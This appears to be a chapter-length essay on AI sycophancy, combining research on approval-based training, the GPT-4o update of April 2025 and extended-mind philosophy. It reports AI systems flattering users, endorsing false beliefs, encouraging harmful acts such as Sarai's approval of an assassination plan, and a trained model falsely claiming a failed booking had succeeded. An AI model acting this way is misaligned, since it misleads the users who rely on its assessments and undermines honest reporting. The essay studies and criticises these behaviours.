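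Weak training can therefore fail to increase agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose the assistant has ten equally likely ways of agreeing. Raters prefer each of nine to the correction 55% of the time, but the tenth is so crass that only 10% of raters prefer it. The nine score 0.2 above the correction and the crass one 2.2 below it, so agreeing answers score slightly worse than the correction on average, and weak training reduces agreement. Stronger training, at a β of 0.1, increases agreement because it almost eliminates the crass answer and strongly favours the other nine. A developer who saw flattery fall under weak training could therefore see it rise under stronger training.

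The effect of training also depends on how often the assistant endorsed the mistake beforehand. The same pressure that raised agreement from 30% to 76% would raise it from 1% to only 7%. Shapira and colleagues note that when a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

They also tested whether real reward models score agreement higher than correction. They took factual questions, added pressure from a user who was wrong, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Next, they had a model draft several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of drafts grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the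 others. The model also agreed more often after full training on feedback than before it.

These results are good evidence that training with a reward that favors agreement produces agreement. They are weaker evidence of how much of the sycophancy in commercial assistants arises this way, because the proofs assume unlimited ratings and perfect optimization, and the experiments used questions with known answers.

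Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.2 would return agreement to its starting 30%. But the developer needs to know which beliefs are false, and ratings don't contain that information. In Nadia's case, the developer would need to know the rent.

### What raters prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early case that human ratings helped cause sycophancy. They found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it or had written it. When users challenged correct answers with "Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When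 a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

All five had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined such feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, and used the features to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, close to the size of the preference in the worked example. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

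When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause of sycophancy. The evidence does not support a stronger conclusion, because all the assistants had learned from feedback and how they would have behaved without it is unknown.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a later paper from Meta, complicates this account. It grades 41,783 examples from three sets of human ratings and, unlike Sharma and colleagues' study, separates cases in which the user deserved agreement from those in which they didn't. In the table, "lead" is the share of all pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

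| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred, when the two differed | Overall lead | Lead when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 59% | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 59% | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The researchers describe the overall preference as weak, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. That alone is not very reassuring, since a 59% preference is stronger than the 55% preference that produced a 76% rate of agreement.

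In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, raters favoured agreeable answers by 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. Much of their apparent preference for flattery was therefore a preference for answers that confirmed a correct claim. But the lead was almost the same, 14.7 points, for contested moral claims, where favouring one side is harder to justify. A reward model trained on such data might also learn to favour agreement even when users are wrong. Sharma and colleagues suggest this possibility, but they did not test it in their analysis of the ratings.

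People may favour agreeable answers because they seem kind, or because they match what the rater already believes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that matching beliefs matters most when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, because that person shares any mistake in the question. The large lead on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, fits this idea, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

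### Agreement that nobody voted for

Agreement can also be a side effect of training for another trait people like, such as warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote the answers in a set of real conversations to make them friendlier while trying to preserve their content. They then trained five models to imitate the friendlier answers. On questions about general facts, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate averaged 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when users added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness.

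As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, neutral style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. Warmth is therefore a more likely cause than retraining in general, though the two styles may differ in other ways. Approval training might produce agreement by rewarding warmth, but this is an inference, because the models in this experiment learned by imitating examples, without raters or rewards.

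Another possible source of agreement is using AI judges instead of human raters. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that AI judges cost a tenth as much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* identifies values that might lead an AI judge to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The researchers trained a small model against judges whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed these values. Emphasizing them produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The wording of a judge's instructions can therefore matter, although the researchers had picked the first set of values to find such an effect.

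Information about a user can make an assistant more agreeable even after training is over. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts, adapted from internet forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. Without information about a user, the rate of sycophantic answers ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

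Adding a short memory profile of a student raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points for the same models. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, had more effect than the information in it. For Llama 4 Scout, conversations raised the rate by 25 points and profiles did not change it significantly, but Jain and colleagues had to discard many of that model's contexts because they led to gibberish. Neither profiles nor conversations significantly changed the rate for GPT 5.1.

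Students found a model's explanations of policy closer to their own political views only when the model had correctly inferred those views.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* found that placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Results differ for long conversations that contain nothing personal. Jain and colleagues found that these made some models more agreeable, while the Meta researchers found that long analytical text made models slightly less agreeable.

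Only the context varied in these comparisons, so the extra agreement did not come from further training. Nobody has shown whether earlier approval training taught the models to respond to profiles by agreeing more. Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, quotes Jain's view that there are many ways to personalize a model without making it overly agreeable, and the GPT 5.1 result supports this view. Testing Nadia's assistant with an empty memory could therefore make it look franker than it is with her.

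### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The release finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

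OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The new model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

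The formula shows how changing only the weights of the two signals could do this. In an invented example, the main signal scores a correction 0.1 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.2 higher than a correction. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the correction gets the higher total, and an assistant that started at 30% agreement falls to about 22%. If the thumbs signal makes up half the reward, agreement gets the higher total and the rate rises to about 41%.

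Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong. OpenAI had used users' approval to help shape the model and then to help decide whether it was ready, so the user trial was badly suited to detecting that the model pleased users too much.

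The timing leaves little doubt that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, but the role of the thumbs signal is much less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it published no comparison that removed one change at a time.

### Why the divergence is hard to see

An approval-optimized assistant need not have anything like the estate agent's commission. In the training objective, the reward represents people's own reactions, and β only limits how far the assistant may move from its starting model. A developer sincerely trying to give people what they want can follow this procedure and still raise Nadia's chance of hearing that a weak plan is excellent from 30% to 76%.

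The problem is that the ratings leave out the user's circumstances and what happens after the answer. Most of the raters were not Nadia, had never seen her bank balance, and rated answers long before any café could fail. Their idea of a helpful answer may also have been loose. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticize developers for leaving crowdworkers to interpret "helpful" for themselves, and cite an experiment by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

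Nadia also sees only one answer at a time. The assistant could have praised her plan before training too, and training only made that answer more common. To notice the change, she would need to compare many answers to the same question from before and after training, which only the assistant's developer can easily arrange.

A developer can miss it too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One group of users wanted to do something harmful, such as relapse into drug use, and gave good ratings to answers that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to identify them from clues about their character and encouraged them,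 while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The trained models often scored little or no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on average ratings and those tests could have concluded that the assistant was well behaved. In another part of the experiment, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The simulated users could not see the error, so they rated the false claim highly.

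These ratings did not come from real people, and Williams and colleagues wrote gullibility into the vulnerable users' descriptions. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with exploitable feedback, but not how much of that feedback real users give. The booking failure does not require unusually gullible users, however, because anyone who rates an answer before learning whether it was true can reward a falsehood by mistake. Nadia's high rating for "excellent" would have been the same kind of mistake.

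### Where commercial interest adds to it

Companies also have commercial reasons to rely on approval. Williams and colleagues point out that users' ratings cost a company nothing to collect, and that optimizing for satisfaction or engagement can improve the product and increase its use. Niculescu (2026), in *When the market asks no price*, reports that Turner and Eisikovits see engagement metrics, data collection and the avoidance of liability as economic pressures towards sycophancy.

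A thumbs-up records that Nadia liked an answer, but engagement, such as a return visit the next day, is something the company wants and may or may not benefit her. If a developer adds return visits to the reward, the assistant does have an outside goal, even though the data still come from the user's behaviour. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that this can place a developer in a conflict of loyalty much like that of a trustee whose own interests compete with the beneficiary's. On Lange's view, the developer can wrong a user in this way even if the user is not harmed, because the duty concerns whose interests guide the developer's choices.

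Commercial interest can also affect which version a company chooses to release after training. Before a launch, OpenAI runs small trials that measure usage patterns as well as ratings and side-by-side preferences. OpenAI does not say in its posts that usage decided the GPT-4o launch, and it withdrew the update within days of release, although users in the trial had seemed to like it. The economic argument and the argument about loyalty both concern incentives, and neither Lange nor Williams and colleagues measured how much sycophancy a commercial motive adds beyond what training on approval alone produces.

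## The case that a confirming assistant is a good extension

Few authors argue outright that an assistant which tends to agree with its user is a good part of that user's mind. A defender has to build the case from general defences of AI as an extension of thought, users' own reports, and arguments against paternalism (interfering with people's choices for their own good).

Clark gives reasons to think that a personalized assistant could be part of someone's mind, but not that a flattering one would be a good part. In 2018 he told the interviewer David Maclean that people would soon routinely extend their minds with "more personalized A.I." In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, he writes that seeing ourselves as builders of hybrid thinking systems should change how we think about the technology's threats and promises. According to New Scientist, he regards such extension as neither good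 nor bad in itself.

### A better fit than the notebook

One can read the trust-and-glue conditions as plain descriptions of how a person uses something. On this reading, what matters is whether Otto does in fact look in his notebook, reach it easily and believe what he finds there, whether or not he is right to believe it. (Other philosophers hold that a resource must earn the trust, which is a much harder test to pass.)

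The first three conditions, read as descriptions, fit Nadia's assistant better than Otto's notebook. The notebook contains only what Otto thought to write down, and he has to find the right page. Nadia can ask about anything in her own words, and the answer draws on two years of her remarks. The assistant also becomes more closely tailored to her the longer she uses it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) note in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* that some theorists count this tailoring as an important part of integration because it makes the person's own thinking more efficient. Osler describes a related idea from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, who call a system an "AI extender" when it is so tightly coupled with someone's thinking that removing it would take away an ability it had given them.

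The fourth condition, past endorsement, looks like a problem, since the verdict on the café was new to Nadia. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo have an example that helps the defender. You are telling colleagues that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but you can't find the word for your complaint about his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse" and you accept it. The word came from someone else, but it expresses an opinion you already held, and by accepting it you make it yours. Nadia's assistant might likewise finish a thought she had begun.

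An assistant may be part of a user's mind even though a company trained it. Clark asked Maclean to imagine aliens whose brains produce detachable, non-conscious modules, which the aliens train separately and keep wherever they are useful. We would probably count these modules as parts of a single alien mind if they were well enough integrated with the rest.

This argument may show that the assistant is part of Nadia's mind, but not that it is a good part. Twin Otto's notebook met the same conditions, and he followed it to the wrong street. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it, and were later highly confident that a rogue word had been on the list all along. People who trust an outside record this readily can be misled by anyone who can change it.

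Ease of use is also weaker evidence of integration for an assistant than for a notebook. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo discuss a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements. The player may feel completely absorbed in the game while the racket anticipates each stroke and alters it in ways the player doesn't fully notice. When a tool intervenes with purposes of its own, smooth use no longer shows that it is only carrying out its user's intentions. Nadia accepted "excellent" as easily as the speaker accepted "abstruse", but the speaker already had an opinion and lacked a word for it. Nadia had asked the assistant for an opinion, and its training had made a pleasant one likely.

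*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that accepting answers automatically is the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. Someone who uses a language model well therefore doesn't meet the condition of automatic acceptance, and is consulting the model rather than extending their mind with it. The paper instead adopts the idea of an AI extender, which doesn't require automatic acceptance and comes with warnings about dependency, manipulation and loss of the skill it extends.

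Clark's 2018 account suggests a compromise. He told Maclean that a person must know what an outside resource contains, roughly how much to trust it, how to combine it with what else they know, and how to access it when needed. These are still facts about the user, so they fit the descriptive reading. Nadia doesn't know how often her assistant calls weak plans excellent, so she doesn't meet the reliability requirement. A user who did know could discount the praise, and the assistant could then count as part of her mind on Clark's terms.

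### Developing an idea before attacking it

Most ideas are weak at first, and early criticism can lead someone to abandon a good one. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a designer who imagines lines on a blank page, pencils some of them in, follows a few, departs from others and keeps correcting until the drawing is right. If a colleague criticized the proportions after three pencil strokes, the designer would not yet have decided what to draw.

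The same could be true of the café. If the assistant first points out that Nadia has no figure for the rent, she may drop the idea before she finds out what attracts her to it, which might be the coffee, the street or the thought of having no manager. An assistant that takes up the idea and develops it with her can help her find out. Otto's notebook can't do this, and neither can a friend who starts with objections.

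*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) defends long conversations with AI on similar grounds. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions readily recognize thinking that ends in a finished product, but tend to overlook thinking that consists of returning to the same material and talking it through. They add that some neurodivergent users find it easier to think when talking to an AI, because they don't have to read faces, guess at implied meanings or hide their differences. They compare this kind of conversation to Socratic exchange, which is a little awkward for a defence of agreement because Socrates mostly showed people that they were wrong.

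Support may help people who doubt themselves too much even more. Suppose Samir thinks he has a 10% chance of getting onto a training course, when 40% of similar applicants get in. If an encouraging assistant raises his estimate to 30%, his estimate is more accurate and he is more likely to apply. A balanced list of his strengths and weaknesses might help him less, because he would probably dwell on the weaknesses.

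But the same encouragement would take Nadia further from the truth, and her approval of it doesn't distinguish her case from Samir's. A confirming assistant might not even encourage Samir. If it follows his view of himself, it will agree that his chances are poor. An assistant helps people like him by correcting them when they underestimate their chances, rather than by confirming what they think.

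The argument about early criticism is sounder, but it doesn't justify the answer Nadia got. An assistant can develop an idea without judging it. It could ask what she would sell on the first morning, and to whom, if the shop opened in March. That treats the plan as a supposition, whereas calling it "excellent" endorses it. Developing the idea properly would also have brought up the rent, since nobody can draft a café's first monthly accounts without it. And even if Nadia needs a period without criticism, it should end before she hands in her notice on Monday.

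### What users say in favour of agreement

People who have experienced sycophancy sometimes defend it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. They used 73 search terms from research papers to collect 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users from July to December 2025. They read the text and sorted it into themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

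By this estimate, people expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in 9.96% of the discussions and serious concerns in 9.46%. Those who valued it often had low self-esteem, lacked supportive friends, or were dealing with trauma or a difficult relationship. Many said validating answers had helped them recognize abuse, manage a mental health crisis or criticize themselves less. Some said the answers had saved their lives.

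Some users defended the behaviour as a form of therapy. One cited the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who held that good therapy depends on "unconditional positive regard" for the client. Another, who worked in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people how much courage it had taken to seek support, instead of just telling them they were wonderful. A third responded to concern about a woman who had found ChatGPT helpful during her divorce, although it only flattered her and never challenged her. This user thought flattery seemed to be exactly what she needed, and that outsiders didn't know her inner experience.

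The two percentages are weak evidence of how many people like sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues describe their counts as estimates rather than true prevalence. Counting emotional words can show that a post is positive, but not what it is positive about. The search terms included "conversation", "letter" and "press", which also appear in unrelated discussions. Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more technically minded than most people.

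The individual accounts are better evidence, and they make it hard to deny that some people found real comfort in these conversations. But they can't establish that agreement was the cause, because the assistant was also patient, friendly and available in the middle of the night.

The appeal to therapy is also weaker than it looks as a defence of sycophancy. A therapist can accept a client completely and still doubt that the client should resign on Monday, because accepting a person doesn't require endorsing all their plans. Telling someone that it took courage to ask for help isn't sycophancy if it's true. Much of what these users defend is warranted kindness, though developers may still struggle to train models to be kind without also training them to agree, as Ibrahim and colleagues' work on warm models suggests. Noshin and colleagues themselves suggest only that sycophancy may have therapeutic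 uses "under professional supervision".

Other users on the forum said that confirmation had made things worse. One with health anxiety said that ChatGPT gave them illness figures whenever they asked, without questioning the request, and that this kept them in a cycle of worry. Like Samir, this person needed something other than what they asked for when anxious.

### A competent adult's choice

The argument from paternalism applies whether or not encouragement does people good. Adults are free to take their plans to an adoring parent instead of an accountant. If Nadia likes to hear that her plans are excellent, a critic who calls this preference unreflective seems to be replacing her judgement with their own. The idea of a reflective interest makes this easy, because critics can call almost any choice they dislike unreflective. If Infante and colleagues are right that people have no consistent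 chooser hidden inside them, "what Nadia really wants" may be what the critic wants for her.

Bye and Kuhlmann come closest to making this argument in print, although their subject is people who relate to AI systems as if they were human, rather than flattery. They presume that users are competent to interpret their own experience, and hold that anyone who wants to override a user's account must first show good grounds. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's standard that an authority is legitimate only if deferring to it helps people act better on reasons that already apply to them. They argue that regulators and companies have not met this standard, and instead treat a user's defence of the relationship as another symptom of the problem.

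Bye and Kuhlmann also describe how such a judgement can produce its own evidence. Warnings lead users to hide what they do, and companies make long conversations harder to sustain. The practice becomes rare, which then seems to confirm that few people had a legitimate use for it. Institutions count the harm of leaving bad attachments alone but rarely the harm of disrupting good ones. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that if the assistant is part of the user's mind, or even just supports their thinking, disrupting it needs a justification proportionate to what the user loses. They appeal to "cognitive liberty", the right to control one's own mental processes.

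The protests over GPT-4o show how strongly some users feel about their assistant. On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It had withdrawn the flattering update to GPT-4o a little over three months earlier. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) recounts that thousands of people protested within hours, and notes that The Guardian and MIT Technology Review stressed how personal the complaints were. In one press report, a student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. It retired the model in 2026, which Bye and Kuhlmann say affected an estimated 800,000 users and caused another backlash.

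Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from X with the hashtag #Keep4o, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Some users objected mainly to losing the choice, and one compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger collection of posts and found that, of the posts it could classify, 14.89% were about experiences with GPT-4o and 9.69% were about users' rights and AI governance.

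Wanting GPT-4o back doesn't mean these people wanted it to agree with them. Some of the posts in Lai's study praised the model's creativity and dependability. An English-speaking user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wanted the option of using the earlier model because the new one struggled with reasoning. A Japanese user missed the model as a friend and had cried all morning. The posts in Lai's study also came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a hashtag for keeping a model are unlikely to represent its users.

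It is also unclear how much users' attachment to the model should count. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, the training that critics object to may have partly caused the protests. Bye and Kuhlmann could fairly reply that this reasoning would discount any user's defence of the model. Since the attachment can't settle the matter for either side, we need to look at users' informed choices.

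Nadia did make such a choice when she asked the assistant to challenge her weak plans. Training on approval worked against that choice by favouring what other people had tended to like. Someone who objects to paternalism should object to this too. Other users also want to be challenged. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 7.97% of the discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. One user had told ChatGPT to challenge their faulty reasoning, and another recommended asking it "What am I overlooking?"

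Mentioning the rent is not paternalistic either. Nadia remains free to resign, and she now knows more about what she is choosing. The tests of her reflective interest also rely on her own judgement after she has heard the figures, rather than on a critic's view of how she should live.

But suppose that she hears the figures, understands that training has tilted the assistant towards pleasing her, and still wants encouragement. The argument's charge would then apply to a critic who called her choice unreflective, and an assistant that insisted on lecturing her would be treating her like a child. Bye and Kuhlmann's demand for good grounds fully applies here. That demand doesn't excuse companies that cultivate dependence, a practice Bye and Kuhlmann explicitly decline to endorse. They want users to control what an assistant remembers and how conversations end, and they remark that a company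 that designs for return visits is in a poor position to call the returning user ill.

### Encouragement and assessment

Whether one-sided support misleads someone depends on what they take it to be. The night before an interview, Nadia might ask the assistant for only a pep talk. She knows she would get the same talk whether her chances were good or bad, so she learns nothing about them from it, though it may still steady her nerves. But when she asked for its opinion of the café, she took "excellent" as an assessment, so that answer could mislead her.

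Some invented figures illustrate how much this matters. Suppose Nadia thinks her plan is equally likely to be good or weak, and the assistant calls 95% of good plans excellent. If she believes it also calls 10% of weak plans excellent, hearing "excellent" should raise her confidence in the plan from 50% to about 90%. If it actually praises 76% of weak plans, as in the earlier example of training on approval, her confidence should rise only to about 56%. Most of the confidence she gains therefore comes from underestimating how often the assistant praises weak plans.

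In Noshin and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's praise had convinced one Reddit user that their project would succeed. When they learned that the praise reflected a tendency to please people, they lost all motivation, gave up the project and said they could no longer tell what was real. The project may have been good, but by then they had no assessment of it that they could trust. Someone who had asked only for encouragement would have lost nothing by learning the same fact.

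Knowing in general that chatbots flatter people doesn't fully protect users. Another user in the study had learned to skip the compliments and read only the substance of each answer. That works for praise, but it doesn't help a user notice a warning the assistant left out. Noshin and colleagues propose that when a request conflicts with preferences stored in an assistant's memory, the assistant should point out the conflict alongside its answer. Nadia's assistant could have reminded her that she had asked to be challenged on plans like this one, and let her choose whether to hear the challenge now or imagine the café first.

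A confirming assistant can therefore be good for its user when she has asked for one-sided support, knows that it is one-sided, and can get a frank assessment whenever she wants one. An assistant that agrees by default and lets her take its agreement as a judgement of her plan doesn't meet these requirements, however much she enjoys it. The requirements also make it less certain that the assistant is an extension of her mind. The pep talk is harmless because she doesn't automatically accept what it says about her chances, but automatic acceptance is one of the trust-and-glue conditions. To call the assistant a good extension, a defender has to relax that condition, as Hernández-Orallo and Vold do with their AI extenders.

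## The case that it is a part of the mind that distorts

Twin Otto's notebook lists the wrong street, but the mistaken entry is still his belief. Anyone who accepts this can hold that Nadia's assistant is part of her mind without showing that it does her any good. On this view, the assistant is a fault in her own thinking, roughly as wishful thinking is in other people's.

### Faults that belong to a mind

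People often reason their way to conclusions they would like to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Many also remember their past as better than it was. These habits mislead people, but nobody concludes that they happen outside the mind. If Nadia had talked herself into the café without an assistant while riding the bus home, her reasoning would have been poor but still her own.

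The parity principle extends this to outside resources. Gertler sets out Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The entries in Otto's notebook explain his behaviour and conscious thoughts in the same way as standing beliefs in his brain do.
2. Standing beliefs in Otto's brain are mental states of his.
3. Anything that plays the same explanatory role as one of a person's mental states is itself one of that person's mental states.
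4. So the entries are mental states of Otto's.
5. Anything that contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.
6. So the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

None of these steps requires the entries to be true, so one can make the same argument about a bias. Imagine an optimist who thinks of a plan, overlooks the missing rent and feels sure of success. Nadia types her plan, reads an answer that doesn't mention the missing rent and feels equally sure. If the optimist's bias is part of the optimist's mind, and the assistant's agreement plays the same role for Nadia, then that agreement is part of her mind, whether or not it is a good part.

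In the original paper, Clark and Chalmers call a person and an outside thing that influence each other a "coupled system", and they point out that removing the outside thing makes the system less competent, as removing part of the brain would. This seems to count against treating the assistant as part of Nadia's mind, since she might have made a better decision about the café without it. But a surgeon who could remove only the wishful part of someone's reasoning would improve their decisions too, even though that part belongs to their mind. Without the assistant, Nadia would also lose two years of notes and plans, and would be worse at many other things.

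Outside resources can also make a person's past look better than it was. Osler describes how Apple Photos gathers a family's Christmas pictures from different years into a film with sentimental music. The film may leave out the year of the big argument, perhaps because nobody photographed it, so the family seems to have been happy every Christmas. A family member's unaided memory might have smoothed over that year in much the same way.

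### Errors the assistant introduces and errors it builds on

Osler writes about "distributed delusions", by which she means false beliefs, memories or life stories that develop through the interaction between a person and an AI system. She uses "delusion" loosely, to cover both clinical delusions and everyday beliefs with little basis in reality. Her framework is distributed cognition, a family of theories, including the extended mind thesis, according to which thinking can spread across people and the things around them.

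In some of Osler's cases the AI introduces the error. She imagines LLM-Otto, who relies on a chatbot that stores his past conversations. He asks it to remind him of his favourite places in New York, and among the real ones it lists the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist. He wanders around Manhattan looking for it. If the chatbot also generated a picture of him at the museum, he might come to remember a visit in some detail. LLM-Otto remembers by asking the chatbot, so on Osler's account his own remembering has gone wrong, as Inga's would if her brain produced a museum that never existed. The usual description is that the chatbot has given its user false information.

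Osler is more interested in cases where the user introduces the error and the AI builds on it. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He believed he was a Sith assassin (the Sith are *Star Wars* villains) and wanted revenge for the 1919 Jallianwala Bagh massacre, in which British troops killed people in India. For weeks he had discussed the plan with Sarai, his chatbot "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. Sarai called the plan "very wise", told him he was well trained, and assured him that it would still work if he went early.

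The chatbot Sarai responded to Chail's ideas, whereas a diary would have kept them as he wrote them, and he seems to have relied on the responses. Osler therefore regards Chail's beliefs that he was an assassin and that his plan would work as spread across him and the chatbot.

Osler thinks Chail used Sarai as a tool for storing and developing his plan, and also experienced it as someone who knew about the plan and approved. When he asked whether it still loved him now that it knew he was an assassin, it answered "Absolutely I do". People depend on one another to check what is real. When Osler hears an annoying ringing, she asks her partner whether they hear it too, in case it is her tinnitus. A chatbot can seem to provide the same check, but it usually starts from whatever the user has said. In Osler's example, a user asks how to recover an inheritance that their mother has hidden in a Swiss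 vault. The chatbot accepts that the inheritance exists and suggests hiring a lawyer.

This would be hard to fix completely even if developers trained their models to flatter less. An assistant can look up whether a museum exists, but most of its information about a user's mother comes from what the user types. Nadia's assistant had information about her savings only because she had provided it.

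Osler also speculates that Sarai may have helped turn Chail's belief into action. Psychiatrists have long noticed that people with delusions seldom act on them. For example, a patient who believes he is a general usually doesn't try to command anybody. If someone else seems to share the belief, it might feel real enough to act on.

The evidence from the court case does not settle this. Durbin, Mackintosh and White (2023) report for the BBC that the sentencing judge concluded Chail had acted on homicidal thoughts that came before his psychosis. He had also tried to join the Army to get close to the Royal Family, and one psychiatrist who treated him saw no striking evidence of psychosis. Sarai plainly encouraged him, but nobody can say whether he would have stayed at home without it. Osler's suggestion about action depends on the answer, though her main claim, that his thinking ran through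 the chatbot, does not.

Nadia also brought her error to the assistant herself, and "excellent" does little more than approve it. If the assistant had then proposed a name, a menu and a date for the opening party, it would have been building on the error as Sarai did. A menu would make the café feel more real to her whether or not she could afford the rent. Good collaborators elaborate on promising ideas in the same way, which makes elaboration both useful and risky.

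### Beliefs amplified in both directions

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that could make such errors grow. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot, which adapts its answers to the conversation so far, goes along with it. The user takes this as outside confirmation and states the suspicion more strongly, and the chatbot then adapts to the stronger statement. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

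To test whether the loop could occur, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play the user and another play the chatbot. The simulated user was given some degree of paranoia and began by saying that its team had not invited it to lunch. The chatbot had one of six characters, ranging from inquisitive to openly encouraging paranoia. The researchers ran ten conversations for each pairing of paranoia level and character, 300 in all, and each conversation had ten turns. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

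In the experiment, the same model played both the user and the chatbot and scored the results, and some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia. Paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the user's next message, with a regression coefficient of 0.374. The user's influence on the chatbot was somewhat larger, at 0.450. Both figures control for how paranoid each side already was. The experiment shows that a chatbot can take up a user's suspicion. Dohnány and colleagues accept that it provides very little evidence about how a person would respond, and they don't know how common this loop of mutual influence is among real users.

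The loop can also occur within one person's thinking. Someone who broods over not being invited to something can become surer each time that it was deliberate, and then interpret the next day's silence the same way. Dohnány and colleagues describe the chatbot version as a "single-person echo chamber", in which users encounter their own interpretations in a distorted and amplified form. This is very close to claiming that the assistant is a distorting part of the user's mind, although they don't put it in those terms.

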